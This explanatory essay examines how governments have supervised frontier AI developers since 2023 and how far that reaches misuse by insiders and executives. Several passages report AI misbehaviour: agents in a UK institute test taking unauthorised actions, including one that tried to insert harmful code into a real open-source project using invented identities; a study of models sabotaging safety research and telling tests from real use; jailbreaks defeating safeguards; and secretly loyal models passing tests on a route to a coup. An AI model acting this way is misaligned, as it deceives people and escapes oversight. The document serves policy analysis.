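# Government supervision of frontier AI developers since 2023, and how far it reaches insiders and leaders

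## Supervisory examination, and the risk from a lab's own staff and leaders

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Before 2023, outsiders relied almost entirely on what these companies chose to publish to learn how they tested their models or what their staff did with them. Governments have since begun to seek this information themselves. The European Union has given the European Commission's AI Office legal powers over the providers of large models. Britain and the United States have set up testing institutes that work with developers by agreement, and California and New York have passed reporting laws. In the autumn of 2026, members of the US Congress proposed putting government evaluators inside the companies.

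Much of this supervision grew out of worry that outsiders would misuse a model, or that a model would behave in ways its makers did not intend. But a developer's own staff use models inside the company first, sometimes for months before release, and some of those models are never released. Whether a government would notice if staff or executives misused a model depends a good deal on who decides what the reviewers examine.

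### Examination and attestation

In a supervisory examination, such as those banks undergo, a public authority sets the scope, the methods and the follow-up. AI companies have more often relied on management-commissioned attestation, in which the company hires an outside firm, agrees on a scope with it and receives a report.

The SOC 2 report is a common form of attestation among technology companies. Under standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, management describes a system and asserts that its controls meet certain criteria. The security criteria always apply, and management chooses whether to add those for availability, confidentiality, processing integrity and privacy. An accounting firm then gives its opinion, either on the design of the controls at one date (Type 1) or on how they worked over a period of months (Type 2). Confusingly, accountants also call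 this work an "examination". Similarly, a company that wants an ISO certificate for information security (ISO/IEC 27001) or for its management of AI systems (ISO/IEC 42001) sets the boundary of the management system, and a certification body audits what is inside it.

Companies pay for their own attestations, and banks often pay for their own examinations through levies that fund the supervisor. But a bank cannot withhold the levy because it dislikes a finding, whereas a company can hire a different accounting firm the next year. Examination can also be less public than attestation. A bank examiner's report goes to the bank's board and the supervisor's files, and the public seldom sees it. A SOC 2 report goes to management and, under confidentiality terms, to customers who ask for it. A company can display an ISO certificate publicly, but the certificate shows little more than the standard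 and the scope it covers.

The consequences of a bad finding differ much more. An accounting firm that finds a broken control records an exception and may qualify its opinion. A certification body can refuse or suspend the certificate. The company then faces a real risk of losing customers, but unlike a supervisor, neither firm can order it to change anything.

Suppose that a bank has lent money to a property company that one of its directors secretly owns. The bank hires an accounting firm to attest to its loan-processing systems, and the firm correctly reports that they work. The firm has no way to reach the director, but a bank examiner does. She can choose a batch of loan files herself and ask the loan officer in private who owns the borrower. US law limits such loans, and the regulator can order the bank to correct the breach, fine the director and, if the misconduct is serious enough,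 remove him and bar him from banking. Examiners also miss such loans, and the record of bank supervision is mixed.

### Proposals to supervise AI developers

Proposals for similar supervision of AI are about as old as the current wave of regulation. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) proposed standards for developers, along with registration and reporting duties that would let regulators see what developers were doing, and discussed giving supervisory authorities enforcement powers. Reporting duties are of limited use when the danger lies in the company itself, because the company writes the report.

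Peter Wills goes further in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*. He defines supervision by two elements that he traces to banking. The first is the power to gather information outside an investigation, so that officials can read internal documents, sit in on meetings and interview employees at all levels without prior suspicion. The second is discretion over how to respond, whether by giving informal advice, demanding changes, delaying a launch or, at the extreme, revoking a licence. The legal basis would be a statute that forbids certain activities, such as training a model above some threshold of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision.

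Wills writes that supervisors could learn of capability gains a developer has not announced and could monitor how developers use AI tools themselves. These are the parts of his proposal most relevant to misuse from within. His examples of serious harm are weapons development and the unintended effects of deployment, and his case does not rest on rogue executives. But the powers he describes would also serve against them, because an official who may question any employee about any project need not know in advance what kind of wrongdoing to expect.

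In *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, Michael Bennett argues that periodic inspections and standardised reports cannot keep up with an industry that moves this fast. He wants regulators who watch one company continuously and come to know it well. He treats physical presence as optional, and finds finance a more instructive comparison than the resident inspectors whom the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at power plants. Continuous supervision matters particularly for internal misuse, because someone may misuse a model over a weekend and leave no evidence for an annual inspection to find.

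Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that statutes should regulate large developers as entities, rather than particular models or their uses. (Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.) A law that regulates the company would cover unreleased models more readily than a rule about products on the market, which could easily miss them.

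Advocates of supervision admit that it has risks. Officials who depend on a company for their understanding of its technology may defer to it, especially when the company could triple their salary. Bennett names regulatory capture as the chief problem with supervision. Officials can also use their discretion arbitrarily, and files full of trade secrets and safety findings make the supervisor a target for hackers. In his longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills accepts that supervision is justified only if no other form of regulation can do the job, the aim outweighs the danger of giving officials such latitude, and supervision could in fact achieve it. He thinks frontier AI meets these conditions. The last is the most open to doubt, because it depends on hiring people whom the developers also want to hire.

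### Insider risk and leadership risk

Insider risk is the risk that employees or contractors misuse their access to models, weights or internal systems. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. An engineer might sell the weights to a foreign government, or a contractor might break into a former employer's network using an internal model that lacks the public version's safeguards.

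Companies know many ways to limit misuse by insiders. A usage log records who ran which model, when, and often for what purpose. Access approvals require an employee to give a reason and a manager to accept it. A two-person rule requires a colleague's consent for sensitive steps, such as copying model weights. These controls can fail, but they make misuse harder to carry out alone and easier to trace.

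These controls also assume that someone more senior reads the log, judges the request and punishes the offender. Leadership risk is the risk that executives, founders or directors, who can direct staff and override controls, misuse the models themselves. A chief executive can exempt a project from logging, appoint the person who approves access, tell both people in a two-person rule what to do, or dismiss an employee who objects. Financial auditors have long called the general problem "management override of controls", and the international auditing standard on fraud, ISA 240, requires them to treat it as a risk in every company, however honest the managers seem.

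When an engineer runs an unlogged model at night, colleagues can see that something is wrong, but a chief executive who asks for the same thing may have a legitimate reason, such as a merger, a sensitive security test or a contract with an intelligence agency. The employee who receives the instruction cannot easily tell an abuse from a secret she has no need to know. A safeguard therefore binds a leader only to the extent that someone the leader cannot overrule or dismiss also controls it. For example, logs could stream to an outside party instead of staying on the company's own servers under an administrator who reports to the leader.

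### The argument that a few leaders could seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that a leader might use advanced AI to take over a state. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, which the research group Forethought published in April 2025, they argue that a very small group, perhaps even one person, could do this, and that established democracies are not immune.

The argument starts from the number of people a coup has always needed. Would-be rulers have had to win over soldiers, police and officials, or at least keep them from resisting, and those people can refuse. Much of a constitution's protection depends on their ability to refuse, since a court order has force only because enough armed people will not act against it.

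The next premise is that AI will become able to do the work of those people, though not necessarily everywhere at once. As AI systems take over planning, surveillance, administration and eventually some of the fighting, a leader needs the consent of fewer people.

That helps the leader only if the systems obey him, and the report describes two ways this could happen. The head of a government or an army might openly replace human staff, who also answer to the law, with AI systems that answer only to him. Or the leaders of an AI project might secretly train a model to be loyal to them. The model would pass its security tests, be deployed, perhaps in military robots, and later act on their behalf.

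Exclusive access is the premise that bears most directly on AI companies, because developers hold their strongest models before anyone else does. If AI comes to do most AI research, a company with a modest lead might widen it very quickly, and for a while a handful of people could command abilities in hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design that no rival or government could match. They could run a great many copies of the model at once, each as capable as a leading expert. At least one developer is aiming to have AI do AI research. After reading the papers Anthropic filed before its share sale, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, is the core of the company's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

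The report then supposes that the group uses these abilities to gather money, influence and military means until it can take control by force or fraud. This is the most speculative step. A company has no army, and superhuman advice does not by itself make a general change sides. The report's earlier premises offer a reply, since they hold that governments will buy AI for their armed forces from a few developers and that a developer's leaders may find allies in office. It is hard to judge how fully this answers the objection, because nobody has yet had the capabilities in question.

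Critics also doubt that exclusive access would last. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum about Anthropic's model Mythos, argues that there is no credible reason to expect other laboratories to stay far behind, and that comparable offensive cyber abilities will reach competitors and eventually open models. That makes it less likely that one company would be far more powerful than everyone else. But the essay also warns that as these abilities spread, fewer people are needed to disrupt digital infrastructure at a well-chosen moment, and a plot might need no more than that. If rivals catch up in a few months, the risk from exclusive access depends largely on what a small group could do in that time, which could change if research itself has sped up.

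Another objection is that the staff would notice and refuse. Staff showed they had power in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and a revolt of employees and pressure from investors brought him back within days. But they used that power to restore a leader against the board, whose job was to oversee him. The concern about leaders also depends on the possibility that they will need fewer staff, so evidence from a company run by hundreds of engineers may not apply to one where AI agents do most of the engineering.

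A commenter on the forum post of *AI-enabled coups* raised a more political worry, without quite endorsing it. People who fear a coup may respond by installing their own allies to supervise or lead the AI companies, or by racing harder against China. The reply was that only one small group could win this way, so anyone's chance of belonging to it is tiny. That is a good reason for most people to prefer neutral safeguards, but it will not dissuade someone who already holds office and thinks his chances are good. The worry therefore applies to supervision too, because an examiner who has deep access to every developer and answers to one politician could add to the risk of a coup.

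One can reject the conclusion about coups and still take leadership risk seriously. An executive would not need an army or a lasting lead to use an unreleased model to read a regulator's email, or to trade on its inferences about other companies.

### What shareholders and trustees can do

In an ordinary public company, the chief executive answers to the directors, and the directors answer to the shareholders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October for its sale of shares that autumn, describes the company's own arrangements in unusual detail. A limited liability company of the seven co-founders owns a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. When the founders act together, public shareholders cannot outvote them on these matters, however many shares the public buys, and new stock does not dilute the founders' majority.

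Anthropic itself tells investors that holders of the public Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote, according to the filing quoted in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The founders could give away 98% of their stock and still keep their say in votes. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote the share, its votes follow the split among Class A holders. This is the only ordinary situation in which outside investors might tip the result. The share lapses once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. Even so, Anthropic (2026) announced that investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion, when the offering closed on 20 November.

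Founder control is common. By a count Lichtenberg cites, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Most of them have no counterpart to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, and a majority of a board can ordinarily replace a chief executive. On paper, Anthropic's leaders therefore face a check that the founders of many other technology companies do not.

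The trust has only indirect control over the company. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that the filing denies the trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy, so they act mainly through their choice of directors. The founders' share elects the other three directors. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, sits on the board, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, chairs it. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that picking five people to oversee such weighty decisions is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped to select the first trustees, which Frazier said could either help to preserve the company's mission or raise questions about the trustees'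 independence. On Mowshowitz's reading, founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Frazier found no explicit rule in the prospectus that only the board may decide to release a dangerous model.

At OpenAI, a non-profit foundation appoints and can remove every director of the commercial company. Under a memorandum with California's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model. Stokel-Walker reports that the chief executive or someone he designates normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, but the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, does not, which is meant to keep him at a distance from the business.

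The power to stop a release is of little help against a leader who does not want to release anything. Trustees, directors and shareholders can also act only on what they know, and most of that comes from management. Shareholders may sue over misleading disclosures, but only after they discover that they were misled. The trust and the foundation can still help, because a determined majority of directors can commission its own investigation, and an executive who knows that may behave better. But these bodies need a source of information that the executives do not control, and an outside authority could provide one.

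### Five questions and a hypothetical case

Whether an authority could play that part depends on its powers, and even more on how it is allowed to use them. Five questions help to assess this.

1. Who sets the scope? If the company does, its leaders can leave their own projects outside it, and a clean report may mean only that the reviewers looked elsewhere.
2. What can the authority compel? A right to ask differs from a right to receive, and documents differ from access to systems or from sworn answers. A developer that cooperates by agreement can also stop.
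3. Is internal use visible? Many duties begin when a company places a model on the market. Misuse by staff or leaders can happen long before that, with a model that customers have never heard of.
4. Can staff speak freely? Where leaders control the records, employees may be the only other source, so it matters whether they can talk to officials alone, without breach of contract and without losing their jobs.
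5. Can the authority act against leaders? A fine on the company falls on its shareholders. A bank regulator can remove the person.

The following hypothetical case involves all five. The chief executive of a large developer asks two system administrators to run an unreleased model for him with usage logging switched off. He tells them the matter is confidential. They have worked for him for years and assume he has his reasons, so they do it. The sessions continue for several weeks, and only he knows what he wants from the model.

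The company's internal controls appear to have worked surprisingly well. Two people took part, which satisfies the two-person rule, and the most senior person in the building approved the access. Nothing was logged, so there are no suspicious entries to find. An accounting firm engaged for a SOC 2 report would probably learn nothing if the agreed scope covered only customer-facing systems. If the scope included research systems and a test happened to cover the right weeks, the firm might record a gap in logging, and management would write the response to that finding.

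An examiner as free to investigate as a bank supervisor would be more likely to find the gap in the logs. She could ask for every period in which logging was off, compare the company's records of computing use with its records of who used what, and speak to the administrators without their employer in the room. She might still miss it, because two administrators are easy to overlook in a company of thousands, and loyal ones may say nothing. If she found the gap, the chief executive would offer an explanation, which might be true. Unless a law or binding commitment required the log, he may have broken no rule, and she would need the discretion to demand a change without proof of an offence.

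In this case, the model never reaches a customer, and during those weeks nobody outside the company suffers harm that they could trace to it. A legal duty triggered by a release or a reportable incident would not yet apply.

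## Government testing by agreement in the UK and US, 2023 to September 2026

From 2023 the British and American governments relied mainly on developers agreeing to show officials models that no law yet covered. For about a year the United States also required developers to report on their training runs under an executive order, which a new president then revoked.

### The promises of 2023

On 21 July 2023 seven companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Ee and O'Brien, *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*). Eight more companies signed in September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and in July 2024 the White House announced that Apple had joined them.

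In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised internal and external red-teaming, in which testers try to get a model to do something harmful, for every major public release. They would focus particularly on biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, and a model's ability to copy itself. The promises applied only to models more powerful overall than anything then on the market, which in practice meant the successors of GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies could choose their own external testers. They would involve governments mainly by sharing information with them.

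One commitment dealt directly with insiders. The companies would restrict access to unreleased model weights to people whose jobs required it, and would run a "robust insider threat detection program" matching the protection they gave their most valuable trade secrets. This was an early acknowledgement that a developer's own staff could be a danger. But the commitment focused on theft of the weights, and an engineer who runs a model for his own purposes without copying the weights has not stolen them. A chief executive could also decide whose job required access, including his own. The text gave no official the right to check whether a company complied.

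The British government took up testing that November, when it hosted a summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and the leading developers made a legally non-binding agreement that governments should take part in testing new models before and after release.

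Both institutes date from that week. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, turned a task force he had set up earlier that year into the AI Safety Institute, now the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Kamala Harris, the US vice-president, and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, announced an American counterpart during their visit, according to the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). The British institute started with £100 million of public money, about ten times the budget of the American one, according to a TIME article excerpted by DiscountMags. Until then, only the companies could run such tests, and they also had a commercial reason to press ahead.

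### The 2024 agreements and an early joint test

The US institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency with no authority to regulate AI companies, so it needed their permission to test their models. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI on 29 August 2024, which would give the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release. The institute would also suggest safety improvements, in collaboration with its British counterpart. The memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

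The two institutes soon jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had access for a "limited period", whose length they did not specify, and gave Anthropic their findings before it released the model on 22 October 2024. Each institute ran its own tests in four areas: biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards.

In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent. The evaluators' software sent it a task, a list of tools and a record of its earlier steps, and the model replied with reasoning and a proposed command. The software ran the command on an isolated virtual computer, returned the result, and repeated the cycle until the model succeeded or ran out of steps. Staff first tried this set-up on practice tasks and corrected problems in their prompts, so that they would not underestimate what the model could do.

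NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* compares the model's scores with those of the best performer among the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o.

| Test | Institute | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% |
| Hacking tasks at "apprentice" level | UK | 36% | 29% |
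| Improving a machine-learning model (average score) | US | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering tasks | UK | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning tasks | UK | 47% | 35% |

In biology, the US institute used multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. The model did much worse than human experts on most of them, but with software tools it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The British institute did not publish its biology findings. In most of the American tests, the model's safeguards failed against publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering a request it should refuse. The British testers could also routinely get past the safeguards.

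Anthropic released the model, as it was free to do. In their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned readers not to take the results as a sign that the model was safe or fit for release. They called their findings preliminary and said that users with more time would probably find more ways to improve the model's performance and evade its safeguards. They also spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so the scores may understate what a determined user could achieve.

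The tests of AI development came closest to examining internal use, because a model that can improve other models is especially valuable to the company that makes it. But the institutes measured how well Claude did this work in their own test environment. They had to be able to send the model prompts and read its answers, and did not need to see what Anthropic's employees were asking the same model to do.

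In December 2024, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) ran a second joint test, on an early version of OpenAI's o1 that lacked some of the protections planned for the public release. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read records of the hacking tasks and judged how realistic they were. Given ten attempts at each of the 40 public challenges, the model solved 45%, against 35% for the best comparison model. The early version also had trouble calling software tools, so the testers had to write workarounds. Such problems are hard to avoid when the developer is still finishing the model, and they take up testing time.

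### Compulsory reports under Executive Order 14110

While these arrangements depended on consent, the US government also used a legal power. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. Section 4.2 of the order told the commerce secretary to require reports from any company that was developing a powerful "dual-use" model or showed an intent to do so (Federal Register, 2023).

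Until the department set its own criteria, the duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to report their current and planned training and how they protected the training process against sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and possessed the model weights, the physical and digital security protecting those weights, and the results of red-team tests. These included tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons or hacking, manipulate events, or replicate itself. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

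The authority came from the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law meant to keep industry ready for national defence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent developers a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) stated that the companies now had to share this information. The Commerce Department said that by that autumn they had reported test results, training plans and computing clusters.

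The bureau then proposed a rule in the Federal Register (2024) to make the reports regular. Each quarter, a company would notify the bureau of any large training run or cluster it planned for the next six months. The company would have 30 days to answer the bureau's questions, and the bureau could then demand clarification within a further seven days. Officials expected the rule to affect at most 15 companies and to require a total of 5,000 hours of work a year.

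Two features of this scheme matter for misuse inside a company. First, the duty began with training, so it applied even to a model that the company never meant to release. Second, the government wrote the questions, and besides the topics in the order, the bureau could ask about any "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security", which is broad enough to cover an executive's secret use of a hacking model.

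The Act itself went further than the survey. It allows the government to issue subpoenas, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony, and a person who wilfully refuses can face a fine or up to a year in prison. In principle, an official could have put the two administrators in the hypothetical case under oath and asked when they had turned off the logs. But she would have needed a reason to ask, and the Act limits these powers to its own enforcement and administration, which includes studies of the defence industry. A chief executive's lawyers could have argued that his private sessions had nothing to do with either. They could also have questioned whether a law about military supply could support a permanent reporting scheme for AI, which no court settled.

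The Commerce Department publicly described a survey that the companies filled in. The topics in the order dealt more with theft and attack from outside than with use by staff. The question about who possessed the weights might have revealed an unauthorised copy, but only if the person completing the form knew of it and reported it.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the White House notified Congress in *House Document 119-28* (2025). The duty to submit safety test results and the unfinished rule both ended that day, according to *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*, an article from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. Trump could end the duty alone because Congress had never written it into a statute. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which did not rest on the order's compulsory powers, survived.

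### California's vetoed audit

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that did not become law. It would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow a safety and security protocol. From 2026, they would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they complied. The auditor would have assessed the company's internal controls too, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had enough authority. The developer would have published a redacted version of the audit report and given the state's attorney general the full version on request.

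The company would have chosen and paid the auditor, as in a management-commissioned attestation, but the bill would have set the minimum scope, so executives could not have limited the audit to customer-facing systems. The bill also protected employees who reported wrongdoing to the authorities. It covered some internal use as well, because a developer would have had to assess the risk of severe harm before using a model for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance.

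A compliance audit would still have been poorly suited to catching the hypothetical chief executive, because the bill covered mass-casualty attacks and damage on a comparable scale, and an executive who reads a rival's email causes neither. But an auditor who tested the internal controls might have found the missing logs and asked about them, which neither testing institute was in a position to do.

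Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security while smaller models became just as dangerous.

### From safety to security

The British institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, as UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* notes. Ministers said it would focus on weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and not on bias or free speech. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He presented the change as a move away from regulation, and asked the centre to focus on demonstrable risks to national security and on the capabilities of foreign models.

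A focus on national security could in principle include insiders. An employee selling model weights to a foreign government would be a standard counter-intelligence problem, and security agencies have long vetted people who handle secrets. But the centre's public work remained focused on models. The change brought the testers closer to the intelligence agencies, which have their own interest in what powerful models can do.

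On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced its largest expansion in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which reports new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI had also renegotiated its older agreements, which MeriTalk identifies as the 2024 deals with Anthropic and OpenAI, to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The agreements provide for tests before release, further assessment afterwards, and joint research. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased leading models.

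Developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. This lets an evaluator measure what a model can do, whereas a test of the public version might measure only how readily it refuses. Staff from other agencies could take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allowed tests in classified settings.

Testing models without their safeguards also helps officials assess insider risk. A developer's own researchers can often use a model before it has safeguards, so these tests show roughly what a dishonest employee could do with it. If CAISI finds that an unreleased model can break into well-defended networks, officials know that everyone with internal access could use it that way, but they still do not know who those people are or what they have been doing.

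CAISI said the agreements were meant to support information sharing and "voluntary product improvements". Its announcement describes no way to make a company fix problems. CAISI was also the industry's main point of contact in the US government, a role that depends on good relations with the companies it tests. A month later, Executive Order 14409 extended voluntary oversight of advanced models but, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains, did not introduce formal licensing.

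### What the British institute can ask for

UK AISI has more money than CAISI and has arguably achieved more with it. The UK government has backed it with £360 million, while CAISI was due to receive about $10 million in 2026, according to News Times' *Inside the British Lab Hunting for Dangers Lurking in AI* (2026). The two figures probably cover different periods, but the gap is large either way. When Anthropic announced its model Mythos in spring 2026, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, and it published findings six days after the announcement.

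The institute's tests have also led to changes. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the testers found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that all of them were fixed before release. A developer has good reason to accept such findings, because acting on them costs little, capable testers provide them for free, and a scandal over a biological weapon would be far worse than the expense of a fix. The incentive is much weaker when a finding would embarrass the person who receives it.

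The British government has signed public memoranda with several developers, including Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025, but none of the memoranda creates a legal obligation. The institute is part of a government department, and no statute allows it to demand a model or enter a company's premises. Labour won the general election of July 2024 after promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, and the new government repeated the aim in vaguer words in the King's Speech that month. The institute still depends on what developers choose to give it.

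In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The Financial Times reported the decision, and *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) describes the concern it caused in the British government. It was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at the time, but the institute had tested its predecessor, Mythos 5, which was similarly restricted.

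An incident during earlier tests may have contributed to this, though neither side has said so. The institute had given agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards. It recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and 17 of the actions involved Mythos 5. In one case, Ticong reports, an agent tried to slip harmful code into a real open-source project run by volunteers, and used invented identities to win over a maintainer. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real harm. Anthropic accepted that failures in security controls and in the model's behaviour had both contributed, and it paused some external cyber evaluations. The incident also shows a drawback of government testing, which is that an institute holding powerful models without safeguards has insiders of its own and needs the same controls over them that it might want in a company.

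According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and copyright, responded that an institute which relies on volunteered models "has no teeth" and called for compulsory tests. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a worrying precedent. This single refusal did not yet make a pattern, since the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only days before. But Anthropic had been among the most cooperative developers, and the institute had no recourse when the company refused.

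### The five questions applied

Testing by agreement differs from both supervisory examination and management-commissioned attestation. Public employees design the tests and public money pays for them, so a developer cannot shop around for a more favorable result. But the developer decides which model to hand over, in what form and for how long, and the institute cannot choose what to inspect in the company.

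Neither institute can compel developers to do anything. While the American reporting duty lasted, the Bureau of Industry and Security had the power to compel them, but the technical skill was in the US AI Safety Institute, another part of the Commerce Department. Together the two might have acted more like a supervisor, but the duty ended before the bureau had finished its rule.

The institutes can see only part of how developers use their models internally. Both have tested models before release, and some of the models CAISI tested were still unreleased when it announced the testing. UK AISI has at times had deeper access to a developer. Ticong recounts that in September 2025 Anthropic disclosed that it had given government researchers systems at several stages of development, configurations that were not public, and internal security information. The security information could help an official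 judge whether the company's controls would stop a thief, but it would show how employees were using the model only if it included their usage records, and nothing Anthropic disclosed suggests that it did.

The British institute has published one study set inside an AI company, and it examines the model's conduct. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage safety research in simulated scenarios where they worked as research assistants at a frontier developer. They also examined whether the models could tell a test from real use, because a model that recognises a test might behave well only when it is being watched. They could read the full written reasoning of the Anthropic models but not of GPT-5, which shows how far the depth of a voluntary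 test depends on the developer.

Tests that catch a model sabotaging research might also help against leadership risk, because they could be adapted to look for a secret loyalty to the company's founders, one of the routes to a coup that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe. But Souly and colleagues did not test for such loyalty. A founder who wanted a loyal model could also send the institute a different version, and the institute would struggle to detect the substitution if it knew the model only through its answers.

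Developers' staff deal with the institutes regularly, and an evaluator may well learn things in conversation that no test would reveal. The published accounts of the American agreements mention no protected channel for such conversations and no right for an official to interview an employee alone. An administrator at a developer who had doubts about his chief executive would have to decide whether to risk his job and a breach of his confidentiality agreement in the hope that a government scientist would know what to do with the information. The scientist would have no power to investigate it but could pass it to someone who did.

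The institutes have almost no direct power over company leaders. They cannot fine an executive, order him to restore a log or remove him from his post. They could publish a damaging finding or warn ministers, which might matter a great deal to a company that wants government contracts, but they would first need to find something. In the hypothetical case, the evaluators would see only the unreleased model's answers to their own prompts. The chief executive could let them test the model in the same weeks as his own sessions, and their tests would not reveal those sessions.

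## The powers the EU AI Act gives the AI Office, 2024

Britain and the United States relied mainly on agreements, but the European Union passed a law, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), usually called the AI Act. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of it concerns AI products such as hiring software. A shorter part covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. This part gives the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, sole authority over the models' "providers", the companies that develop them and put them on the market. The providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026.

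### Models with systemic risk

The strictest duties apply only to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the legal category for the most capable models. Under Article 51, a model belongs to this category if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the revoked American executive order. The Commission is reviewing the EU threshold, as it notes in *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*.

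Because the threshold depends on computing, not sales, a developer can usually tell in advance that a model will cross it. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing this. The Commission explains in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that the duty applies while the company is still developing the model. The AI Office may therefore learn of a model well before any customer does. Officials learn from the notice that the model exists, but not who in the company is using it.

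### The duties in Article 55

Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks from their development, release or use. Providers must also report serious incidents to the AI Office and keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure. The statute covers these duties in a few lines, and a voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025 explains them in more detail.

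The security duty is the one that most directly concerns insiders. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, lists unauthorised access and model theft among the dangers, and physical access controls among the remedies. These measures should stop thieves such as an engineer who copies the weights to sell them. They do less against a chief executive, who can authorise his own access.

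Incident reports would probably not expose the chief executive either. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property, serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The unlogged sessions in the hypothetical case had no such visible result. If he had used the model to read a regulator's email, that might count as such a breach, but the company would have to discover what he had done and then report it.

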